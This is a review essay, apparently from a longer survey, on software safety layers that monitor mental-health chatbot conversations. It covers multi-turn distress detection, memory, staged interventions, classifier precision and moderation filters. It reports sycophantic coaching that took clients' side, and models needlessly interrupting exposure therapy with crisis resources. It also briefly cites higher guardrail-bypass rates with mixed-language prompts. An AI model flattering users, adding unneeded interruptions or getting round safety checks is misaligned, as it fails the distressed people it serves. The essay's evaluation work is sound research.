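*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found much the same pattern in an audit of nine widely used chatbots. When simulated users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities talked to them, risk typically accumulated over several turns. The replies were often supportive when read one at a time, but together they reinforced whatever was keeping the user unwell. An example would be reassuring someone with health anxiety every time they ask.

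The definition of affective harm is hard to turn into software because it includes harm the user would deny. If a user says a companion chatbot has made them happier, but a program classifies them as dependent on it, someone needs a standard for deciding which is right. Ifländer and colleagues accept that users' reports at the time can't settle this alone and that good measures don't exist yet. The layers built so far track narrower things, mostly symptoms of depression and signs of a crisis.

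### The same five remarks, together or apart

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three community mental health support workers in London to test how much it matters whether signs of distress arrive together or spread out. They wrote an everyday conversation of 21 user messages, about things like what to cook with pasta and an egg or how to reply to a friend. They then inserted five passing remarks, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The nine scenarios covered each problem at three increasing levels of seriousness.

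One version put all five remarks in the last message, and the other put one each in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers set the minimum they would expect from the final reply, which ranged from gently suggesting that the person get support to putting the task aside and dealing with the person's safety first.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
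|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out. Only one accepted a weaker response, and only in one scenario.

Every model had received the entire conversation by message 21, including all five remarks, so missing information can't explain the weaker replies. The models gave the remarks less weight when other text separated them. A layer that only stores the transcript and passes it on would therefore not fix this problem.

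Although GPT-5.5 scored only 3%, it made at least a gentle suggestion in 71% of the spread-out conversations. The support workers wanted more than that in eight of the nine scenarios. Peart and colleagues scored only the last reply, so a model that suggested a doctor at message 16 and then simply did the task at message 21 would fail. A Claude model did the scoring and Claude models came out best, which raises a concern about bias. That concern is smaller because Peart independently scored 80 of the replies and agreed closely with the Claude scorer (a weighted kappa of 0.93). The team ran the models with reasoning switched off and with no system prompt or safety classifier. The experiment therefore shows what these models do without a layer, and people using the companies' own apps may get better replies.

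### What to carry forward

One way to keep track of a person is to store their mood as numbers and update them. *Mind Companion* (2026), a conversational system for psychotherapy, stores six values between 0 and 1, for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It keeps them on three time scales: the latest message, the current session, and the long term. Each session starts from the long-term values, and when it ends the system updates them:

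new long-term value = 0.4 × session value + 0.6 × old long-term value

Suppose a user's long-term sadness is 0.2, and three sessions in a row end with sadness at 0.9. The long-term value rises to 0.48, then 0.65, then 0.75. One bad session moves it noticeably, and several in a row move it most of the way to 0.9. Each session also multiplies the weight of earlier values by 0.6, so after five sessions the original 0.2 has a weight of 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

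Averaging sadness scores is a reasonable way to track a user's mood, but the average doesn't record facts the user has disclosed. If a user once says that they have a plan to end their life, that statement may matter just as much six sessions later.

A layer can keep such facts in written notes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With such a note, a question about the height of local bridges would look like a possible sign of suicide risk, even if the user had mentioned suicide only in an earlier conversation.

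In OpenAI's internal tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, and it also trained ChatGPT to use this context more carefully, so the increase can't all be credited to the notes. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a little concerning, because a mistake in a note can affect how the model treats someone in later conversations. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so most of the remarks that Peart and colleagues used, about poor sleep or losing interest in food, would probably never lead to one.

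Both methods try to describe the user. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes recording what the chatbot does instead, because its replies can be inspected directly, while whether a reply hurts someone depends on the person. A program would flag narrowly defined risky behaviors in each reply and add them up over the conversation. In multi-turn test conversations, flagged behaviors appeared together in the same reply, and continued from one turn to the next, far more often than expected by chance, which is a good reason to look at runs of replies. This doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and the paper states that a single flag is not evidence of harm. But for the user who complains about their partner every evening, how often the chatbot simply agrees may be the only practical signal, since the user's mood might be fine throughout.

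More memory can also make a chatbot worse. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, runs an AI coach for clients to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians reviewing the coach's conversations found it taking the client's side in quarrels. The more of the client's account the coach had in memory, the more it mirrored the client's feelings about the other person. The company gave the coach less of the earlier conversation, and the coach's scores for avoiding flattery improved.

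Noticing a slow decline requires a long history, but keeping some distance from the user's version of events may require a shorter one. A separate layer can do both, because the safety check can use months of history while the model that writes the replies receives a few recent messages and perhaps a note. None of these systems has tested that split directly, but it is one of the better practical arguments for having two components.

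### A check every three turns

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents EmoGuard, a layer for services like Character.AI, where chatbots play characters, some of them deliberately unpleasant. After every three turns, three modules examine the chat. The Emotion Watcher checks for distress, the Thought Refiner checks for distorted or illogical thinking in the user's messages, and the Dialog Guide suggests where to take the conversation. A fourth module, the Manager, combines their findings into advice for the chatbot, which then writes its next replies in character.

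One of the test characters is Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive. Without the layer, Alex tells a user who asks for help to beg from someone else. EmoGuard's advice for such a chat is to use a calmer, slightly less detached tone and to mention the strength that people find in close relationships. In the printed example with the layer, Alex is milder but still says of feeling vulnerable that "only the weak let it control them". A depressed user might not find this much better. It is hard for a layer to make a character kind when the user chose it for being harsh.

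Checking only every third turn takes less computation than checking every turn, but an alarming message sent just after a check goes unexamined until the next one. Qiu and colleagues write that real use would also need emergency safeguards and expert supervision.

EmoGuard was tested on simulated patients. GPT-4o played each patient from a written profile of beliefs and ways of coping, which psychologists had helped create. The patient talked with a character for ten rounds, enough for three checks, and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, before and after. It scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3 each, for a total between 0 and 27. A rise of five points or more counts as clinically significant.

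The team tested EmoGuard on two combinations of character and chat style that had looked risky in an earlier round. Without EmoGuard, 9.4% of simulated patients got significantly worse with the character Alex, and 4.2% did with Possessive Demon. With EmoGuard, none did with either character.

In the earlier round, however, the rates without EmoGuard were 29.2% for Alex and 8.3% for the demon. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why the rates were so much lower in the second round. The earlier round used three patients and eight conversations each, so 29.2% is 7 conversations out of 24 and 8.3% is 2. No whole number of conversations out of 24 gives 9.4%, so the second round must have had a different size. The smallest sample that gives 9.4% is 32, with 3 cases. A sample of 96 would fit all the published percentages, with 9 cases for Alex and 4 for the demon, but the paper doesn't include the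 sample size.

A likely reason for the drop is how the team chose the combinations. If results vary a lot from run to run, the combination with the worst score got that score partly by chance and will tend to look better when measured again. Results do seem to vary a lot. Another character, Sukuna, made 4.2% of patients significantly worse in the first round and 33.3% in a separate test of EmoGuard's parts, on what the paper describes as the same measure. Both tests used the same chat style and no layer. The fall from 29.2% to 9.4% for Alex also happened without a layer, and it was twice as large as the fall after the team added one.

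The zeros still have some value, since EmoGuard also reached zero in the Sukuna test, where there was more room to improve. In that test, removing the Dialog Guide did the most damage (20.8% of patients got significantly worse) and removing the Thought Refiner did the least (4.2%). If the samples were around 96, a drop from nine cases to none would be hard to put down to chance, but if Alex's sample was 32, the drop was from three to none and could easily be chance.

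A language model playing a psychologist then identified what had gone wrong in the worst conversations, and EmoGuard added these lessons to its modules' instructions. After one revision, the share of Alex's patients whose scores rose by more than three points fell from 8.3% to zero. Because the lessons and the scores came from the same simulation, the improvement may not carry over to other patients. In a separate test with characters that ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, EmoGuard at first only moderately reduced the share of patients who got worse. It took up to two rounds of revision to cut that share by more than half.

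A bigger doubt is whether the PHQ-9 suits this test, since it asks how often each symptom has bothered someone over the past two weeks. Ten rounds of chat can't change how often a person slept badly last week, so a real patient who answered literally would give nearly the same answers before and after. When a simulated patient's score rises by five points, the model playing the patient is probably continuing a conversation that has turned gloomy. EmoGuard makes conversations less gloomy, which is good, but that isn't the same as preventing depression.

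*The Average Patient* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared 17 language models playing psychiatric patients, including GPT-4o, with real people who had the same total scores. On the PHQ-9, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for less than 5%. Two answer sheets from the same model also differed several times less than two from real people. Richer patient profiles reduced this sameness but did not remove it. Twenty-four conversations with three such patients are therefore a much narrower test than 24 conversations with different people. Qiu and colleagues repeated their measurements of the characters with Claude 3 Haiku in place of GPT-4o and found similar trends. This rules out a quirk of one model, but the trends could still come from a tendency that language models share.

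### From a diary entry to an alarm

A layer that follows someone for weeks needs options between staying silent and referring them to a crisis line. People will stop confiding if every doubtful message leads to a hotline number, but help may come too late if the layer responds only to unmistakable emergencies. Graduated intervention, which borrows from the "stepped care" that health services use, matches the response to the level of risk. In *SLIP & ETHICS*, Kim (2026) built a scheme of this kind for a Korean journaling app in which an AI responds to users' diary entries.

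SLIP (Staged Layers of Intervention Protocol) has three levels of response. "None" leaves the app as it is. "Soft" is a gentle check-in, such as asking whether the user is sleeping well and taking breaks. "Hard" shows crisis resources and records an alert for the staff. Each diary entry goes through up to four stages.

In stage 1, a language model gives the entry two scores from 1 to 5. Affect intensity, a, is how directly and vividly the writer expresses emotion. Narrative dynamism, m, is how much drive the writing has, whether the events are happy or sad. The program then goes down a list of rules and stops at the first that fits:

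| Rule | Condition | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ 1.0 and m ≤ 1.0 | Hard | Numbness and a collapse of activity |
| 2 | a ≥ 4.5 and m ≥ 4.5 | Soft | Very high energy, which needs a second look |
| 3 | m ≥ 4.0 and a ≤ 2.0 | Soft | High activity, little engagement |
| 4 | a ≤ 2.0 and m ≤ 2.0 | Soft | Generally low |
| 5 | a ≤ 2.0 or m ≤ 2.0 | Soft | Low on one score |
| 6 | Anything else | None | Normal range |

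Because the scale starts at 1, rule 1 applies only when both scores are the lowest possible. Any entry that fits rule 3 or 4 also fits rule 5 and would get the same response, so those two rules change only the recorded reason. Kim chose the thresholds by judgment and adjusted them while the app was running.

Stage 2 adds tags for what the entry contains. A warning tag such as "hopelessness" raises the response from "none" to "soft", and a tag for self-harm or suicide raises it to "hard". A crisis tag must pass two checks before it takes effect, which helps prevent false alarms. In one real entry, a cheerful user wrote that they had done something "according to one's philosophy", a single word in Korean that happens to contain the word for "abuse". This set off a child-abuse alert, and the checks cancelled it because the entry's mood score was 85 out of 100 and its positive tags outnumbered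 the negative ones. But the checks accept a crisis tag only if the mood score is below 30, so they could also cancel the alert for a calm and grateful goodbye note, which might score well above that.

Stage 3 is the only stage that can lower a response. When stage 1 finds a suspicious pattern, stage 3 uses a second language model to read the entry and can cancel the alarm if the writer seems healthy. Stage 4 looks at the last seven days. It sets the response to "hard" after three days in a row at "soft" or above, five such days out of seven, or swings between very high and very low energy. If a recent response was "hard" and today's entry looks fine, stage 4 sets the response to "soft" to keep watch for a while.

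Stage 3 exists because of a principle Kim calls "do not pathologize high energy". Someone absorbed in a project they love can write very much like someone early in a manic episode, and a check-in after every good day would be insulting. In one real case, a user's entry about a creative project scored a = 4.6 and m = 4.7, and rule 2 produced a "soft" alarm. The entry described work toward a clear goal, and the second model classified it as "engaged-flow" with a confidence of 0.91 and cancelled the alarm. The same thing happened with all five real entries that triggered rule 2. These cancellations look sensible, but Kim reports no independent check of how the writers were doing.

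To test how SLIP responds when high energy is a warning sign, Kim ran it on a month of AI-generated daily entries by a fictional user. On days 9 to 16, the user sleeps two to four hours a night without feeling tired, spends more than $1,500 on impulse, makes grandiose plans and stops taking medication. Kim avoids clinical labels, but this is what a manic episode looks like. SLIP responded with "none" on all eight days. On day 14, after two hours of sleep and a $500 purchase, the model tagged the entry "flow-state". SLIP first responded with "hard" on day 20, after the crash, when the user wrote that they didn't know why they were alive.

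The intensity score never went above 4.0, so rule 2 didn't apply. The happy tone kept the warning tags from taking effect. Stage 1 found nothing suspicious, so the second model never read the entries. The important facts, about sleep and spending, were plainly written in the entries, but neither a nor m measures them.

The seven-day history didn't help either, because it counts earlier interventions and there had been none. A record of past alarms is useful for repeated moderate worries, such as a week of low entries, but it can't detect a pattern whose separate parts never set off an alarm. Peart and colleagues tested this problem, and it is the main reason for following someone over time. A history that stored facts such as hours of sleep per night could have detected this episode by the second or third day.

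Kim tried a different fix, adding three tags for needing little sleep, grandiosity and impulsive spending, and ran the same entries through three models. GPT-4o-mini still detected none of the eight days. GPT-5-mini detected five, with one false alarm on ten entries by a healthy, energetic user, and GPT-5 detected six with no false alarms. On four of those six days, GPT-5 gave high enough scores to trigger rule 2, and the new tags accounted for the other two. The price per entry rose from $0.002 to $0.045 and the time from 3 seconds to 75. That delay is acceptable in a diary app that analyzes entries after the user has finished writing, but it is too long for a live chat.

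Because the system remembers earlier days, detecting six of the eight is enough to make stage 4 escalate to "hard" by the end of the episode. With only two days missed, at least five of the last seven count. But all eight days belong to one invented person, and Kim added the tags after seeing what the system had missed in those entries. The retest shows that a more capable model can recognize this episode, but gives little evidence of how often it would recognize a real one.

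Another invented user, with a history of trauma, received a "soft" for about 25 of 31 entries (81%) and a "hard" for one (3%). If these were daily entries, the results don't fit the rules. With only six other days to break them up, the 25 "soft" days must include a run of at least four, and stage 4 turns three in a row into a "hard". Kim doesn't explain the mismatch. Perhaps the entries were further apart, or the seven-day history wasn't active in that test. A user who got 25 gentle check-ins in a month would probably learn to ignore them.

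No stage recognized the same user's line "I wish tomorrow morning wouldn't come" as a sign of suicidal thoughts. The message from the person who lost their job, about not seeing the point any more, is about as indirect, so the stages could easily miss it too.

The evidence from real use is thin. Over about ten weeks, the app analyzed 68 entries by ten people. SLIP's responses were switched on for 36 of those entries, and it returned "none" for 32 and "soft" for four. It never returned "hard", the most important response, so the published data include no case of a real user receiving it. Kim presents the results as preliminary. She works at HUA Labs in Seoul, which appears to make the app.

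### When an alarm reaches a therapist

Grow Therapy's coach, whose users already have a therapist, has been used far more, in 352,649 conversations over ten months. Every message a client sends goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply and the other checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence at home. If the concern is minor, the coach asks about it, such as by asking a client who describes fights with a partner whether they feel safe at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides when the client can use the coach again.

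This lets the highest level of response do more than give a hotline number. *Mind Companion* also ends the conversation and shows emergency numbers when it detects a crisis. Someone alone at night could feel punished for being honest when the conversation ends, so it helps if a person who knows them will follow up. Most users of general chatbots, however, have no therapist for a layer to notify.

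The company has another language model score every conversation. Clinicians read those with low scores, those where the safety system stepped in, and a random sample of the rest. Scult and colleagues support this selective review with research on vigilance, in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. The clinicians judged conversations to be poor about four times as often when the model had flagged them as when it hadn't.

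Their reviews also changed when the layer steps in. Clients who described symptoms of panic were getting crisis resources they didn't need, because the safety model treated panic as an emergency. The company adjusted the thresholds, and according to Scult and colleagues, unnecessary interruptions fell without any loss in detecting real danger. A simulation would be unlikely to prompt this kind of correction, because somebody would first have to think of simulating panic.

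However, the paper gives no figures for that claim, such as how many real crises the safety model caught or missed. The study had no comparison group, and three of the five authors work for the company. In 61.9% of conversations, clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end, but a language model did the scoring, and people may feel somewhat better after writing about a problem to anyone or anything. Clinicians already read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which could give a rough estimate of how many crises the safety model misses. That estimate would be the most useful number for the company to publish next.

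## How reliably can software read distress and moral context?

A safety classifier can miss a real crisis or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. A classifier that flags every sad message will miss almost no crises, but it will interrupt many people who are fine. Because crises are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real crises even when the classifier judges 99% of messages correctly.

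### A million messages

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that a classifier catches. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real cases, and it depends on both the classifier and how common real cases are.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, that is 500 with such signs and 999,500 without. Take an illustrative classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

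- It catches 95% of the 500 real cases, which is 475, and misses 25.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the 999,500 harmless messages, which is 9,995.
- Its precision is 475 / (475 + 9,995), or about 4.5%.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to about 1,000 and increases precision to 32%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead would increase precision to only 4.8%.

At 4.5% precision, about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. If the layer called the police each time, nearly 10,000 people would get a visit they didn't need. If it asked how the user was coping, the same people would lose a few seconds, and their answers would give the layer new evidence to check. If this second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep about 451 of the real cases and 100 of the false alarms, for a precision of 82%. In practice, precision would be lower because the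 mistakes would overlap. For example, a novelist writing about a suicidal character could trigger both checks. But the layer can still respond mildly to a weak alarm and use the reply to decide whether a stronger response is justified.

The 0.05% is uncertain because OpenAI needed some method of detection to produce it. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would flag 0.05% of messages even if nobody were suicidal. OpenAI describes its estimates as initial and warns that they may change materially. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.01%, the illustrative classifier's precision would be below 1%.

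Newer figures cover more than suicidal thoughts. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The share was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, 23 times as high, when they counted every conversation that touched on mental health.

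The higher figure needs some caution. Checked against human labels for 370 conversations, the classifier had a specificity of 95%, so it would flag about 5% of a collection that contained no mental health talk. Its precision was 67% in that check, where the scores imply that about one in ten conversations concerned mental health. If the share is lower in the full collection, the precision there is lower too.

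Emotional context in the broad sense is more common. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships and personal reflection, and another in which roughly 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026 involved personal guidance.

### What classifiers score in tests

Published scores can look much better than the illustrative classifier's. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from Verily, a Californian health technology company, on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half the messages showed a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse. The filter flagged 99.0% of these and left 99.2% of the rest unflagged.

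This test was fairly easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones were about topics like appointments, insurance and lab results. On 794 mental health messages from a collection by the chip company NVIDIA, the filter's sensitivity held at 98.2% but its specificity fell to 85.9%. The table applies these scores to the same million messages, 500 of them real cases.

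| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 95% | 99% | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| Verily filter, scores from its own test set | 99.0% | 99.2% | 7,996 | 5.8% |
| Verily filter, scores from the NVIDIA set | 98.2% | 85.9% | 140,930 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter, scores from the Verily set | 41.9% | 99.9% | about 1,000 | 17% |

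The 0.3% is too pessimistic for a general chatbot, because few classifiers would flag a recipe as a sign of suicide risk. But it suggests that most false alarms will involve people who write about their feelings. OpenAI's general-purpose filter has the best precision in the table but missed more than half of the crises, so a buyer who looked only at precision would choose the wrong product. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise too many false alarms to run without human review. Eight of the paper's nine authors report working for Verily and holding equity in it.

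*Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) tested Llama models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite posts from mental health datasets in safe, borderline and unsafe versions. Each unsafe version belonged to one of six categories, such as suicide and self-harm, violence, or drugs. Given only the category names, the largest model chose the right category for 58% of the unsafe texts and the smallest for none. With a few examples in the prompt, these figures rose to 74% and 18%.

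After training on the task, the smallest model averaged 86% over three categories, slightly ahead of the largest model with examples in its prompt (83.5%). A model this small can run on a phone, so the user's messages wouldn't have to leave the device. But on suicide and self-harm, the category that matters most for a layer, it scored 81%, while the largest model scored 95%.

Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned GPT-3.5's style. By design, the unsafe texts also contained explicit danger, which real messages often lack. Three trainee psychotherapists agreed with only about 85% of the labels in a sample, so differences between scores above that level may not be meaningful.

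By September 2026, general chatbots recognized nearly all open disclosures of suicidal thoughts without a separate classifier. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The opening lines ranged from a wish to fall asleep and never wake up to a stated intention to die that day. The chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, including those that opened with passive wishes much like the diary line that SLIP missed. None of the openings was harmless, so the test measured only sensitivity, and a chatbot that recommended outside help to everyone would have scored 100%.

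### Judging the whole conversation

If a classifier checks every message and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (99% specificity), a harmless conversation of 40 messages has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the mistakes are independent. A classifier that judges the entire conversation once has only one chance to be wrong and more evidence to use.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations with real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model that judged whole conversations flagged 11, including all six. Its specificity was 99.2%, the same as the Verily filter's on its own test set, but its precision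 was only 54.5%, because five of its 11 flags were false alarms.

Most of that difference comes from how rare real cases were. They made up 1% of Ash's conversations, and at that rate even the illustrative classifier would have a precision of 49%. The sensitivity result is also less certain than "six out of six" suggests, because with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 54%.

The language model reviewed conversations after they ended, so it could audit Ash but not intervene. Ash also has a classifier that runs during the conversation, and in 20,000 sessions clinicians confirmed 80 cases that it had missed. If 1% of those sessions were real cases, there were about 200, and the live classifier caught only about 60% of them. This estimate is rough because the 1% is based on six conversations. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, which is a good reason not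 to rely on the classifier alone.

Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the live classifier didn't react. A person shown only those later messages would also have missed their meaning.

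Waiting to see more of a conversation delays help. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on partial Chinese group chats. With only 30% of a chat visible, models could dismiss irrelevant chats, but they recognized suicide attempts, the most urgent class, poorly until they had seen most of the conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a better result for a safety layer tested on 662 conversations. The layer's classifier typically first flagged risk at the same turn as expert annotators. The average gap was 1.9 turns, so it must have been much longer in some conversations. Three quarters of the conversations were unsafe, so the test is a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary use.

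A layer could instead add up alarms as the conversation goes on, but alarms in the same conversation aren't independent. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* found that different flags appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as chance would predict. Treating each alarm as separate evidence would therefore make the layer's estimates far too confident.

### The experts disagree

In all of these scores, the correct answer is somebody's judgment. When OpenAI had clinicians rate whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

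Experts also disagree about how to classify users' messages. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, asked four experts to sort 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. The experts also often disagreed about whether risky behavior was a crisis, but they rarely confused the remaining categories. The correct label is therefore least clear for milder cases, which a layer would handle far more often than emergencies.

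GPT-4o-mini agreed with these experts slightly more than they agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.55). This doesn't show that the model reads distress better than they do, because a model whose answers fall between those of four people can agree fairly well with each of them even if only one of the four is right.

Training the raters seems to help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a psychologist and two counselors or therapists rated each of 90 simulated conversations after practicing with shared criteria. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) puts the reliability of those ratings at 0.77, where 1 is perfect. This shows that clinicians can learn to apply the same criteria, though the criteria could still be wrong.

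Emotion labels are less well founded, because psychologists dispute the categories. Ifländer and colleagues point out that most datasets use short lists of basic emotions, derived mainly from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Plutchik. These lists are based on the assumption that people everywhere express emotions in the same way, which many researchers contest. They also count frustration as anger and leave out whom the emotion is directed at. Someone angry with their boss after losing a job would get the same label as someone angry with themselves, although the second person may need more attention.

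The labels also come mostly from onlookers, not from the people who wrote the texts, so a classifier trained on them learns to predict what a stranger would think. An onlooker may not know that "I'm going to kill you" was a message to a sister who borrowed a jumper, or that "he likes to know where I am" describes a husband the writer is afraid of. The same problem arises between cultures, as when Chang's system flagged a French greeting.

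Its mistakes may also vary with the user's gender, race or religion. Ifländer and colleagues summarize studies in which models, given identical scenarios, attributed sadness or joy more often to women and aggressive or dominant emotions more often to men. Other studies found that models stereotyped Black people as angry, with similar patterns for religion. A layer with these biases might console a woman who is furious about being mistreated, or try to calm a Black user who is frightened. The summary gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often this would happen.

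Even a small gap could matter. If specificity were 99.9% for one group and 99% for another, false alarms would be ten times as common in the second group, while overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Language could also produce such gaps. Suhas and colleagues cite an experiment in which attempts to get around safety guardrails succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the messages mixed languages. Those were deliberate attacks, but many people routinely mix languages when they write to their families.

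### Moral context

Suppose a user writes that they are going to stop visiting their elderly father. A layer needs to know some facts, such as whether the father was violent and whether anyone else looks after him. But two people who agree on those facts may still disagree about what grown children owe their parents, and neither more information about the family nor a better classifier will settle that disagreement. A test of moral judgment needs a list of correct answers, so its score measures agreement with whoever wrote the list.

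Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three companies' moderation filters on 258 counseling transcripts and showed how much the results depend on each filter's rules. OpenAI's filter flagged 2% of the material, Google's 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from one rule, which treats specialized medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Giving advice is part of a counselor's job, so the filter flagged ordinary counseling. Llama Guard may have interpreted the transcripts correctly but applied a rule that makes no sense in a clinic.

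The filters were also bad at detecting replies that the researchers considered harmful or inappropriate for a therapist. Llama Guard caught 34% of these, OpenAI's filter 9% and Google's 3%. Llama Guard also flagged about 33% of the acceptable replies, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 0.51, barely better than chance. A small model that Kim and colleagues trained for the task caught 51% of the harmful or inappropriate replies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.58.

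They also tried giving the filters one another's rules, but the results weren't useful. OpenAI's filter, for instance, still applied its own fixed categories. This makes it hard to build the layer from ready-made filters if users are to choose its values, as Watson and colleagues want. A general language model can take new rules in its prompt, but someone would have to test it on each set of rules.

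A layer can avoid some of this by describing the situation without judging it. A test can score how accurately the layer reports whether the user has mentioned violence and whom the decision affects. The layer could pass these answers to the underlying model and let the user decide what they owe their father.

### Acting on an uncertain reading

The best reply to these doubts is that a layer can be useful without diagnosing anyone. People ask their friends if they are all right with very little evidence that something is wrong, and although the worry is often mistaken, asking rarely does any harm.

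Let p be the precision of an alarm, B the benefit of stepping in when the alarm is real, and C the harm of stepping in when it is false. Stepping in is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, or B/C > (1 − p)/p. The benefit must therefore be about 21 times the harm at 4.5% precision, and about twice the harm at 32%. A gentle question easily meets this condition, since even a small chance of helping a suicidal person is worth more than 21 moments of mild annoyance. Ending the conversation or alerting the police needs much better evidence. A mild response also lets designers set a lower threshold for alarms and so miss fewer people, although those still missed get no help.

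This seems right as long as C is small, but sometimes it isn't. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, patients deliberately relive a traumatic memory, and the distress is part of how the treatment works. Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 scenarios from this kind of therapy. A panel of three language models scored the four models between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But the models interrupted the exercise to calm the patient, offered false reassurance and inserted crisis resources. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. These habits came from the models' own training, but a separate layer that inserted a crisis line would interrupt the exercise just as much. Few users of a general chatbot are doing exposure therapy, so this mainly concerns clinics.

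For everyone else, the problem is repeated false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, someone who sends 50 of them a day would get a needless check-in about every other day. A crime novelist or a nurse on a cancer ward would get many more, and would probably soon stop reading them.

B is harder to estimate than C. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it. In their test, the simulated user refused each referral, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral in its reply to the first refusal, but it asked about the user's safety after every refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always kept recommending help through all ten refusals but asked about safety in only 2% of its replies to them.

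Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them, although finding and solving such obstacles is a central part of training laypeople to help someone who is suicidal. Nepal and colleagues add that researchers have yet to test which kind of follow-up gets more people to seek help, so for now anyone using the formula has to guess the value of B.

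## How does training the model itself differ from adding a layer?

A layer can add a note to the job-loss message, telling the model to ask how the user is coping before it offers CV tips. Training changes the model's weights to make it more likely to ask without such a note, in every application that uses it.

### How a model learns to ask first

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and learns to predict what comes next. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that good predictions probably require some representation of people's feelings, since a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. The training text contains both kind and cruel replies, so a pretrained model can produce either in answer to the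 job-loss message.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a particular character. Companies don't disclose the details, but *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) lists three common methods that rely on example replies, human ratings and written principles.

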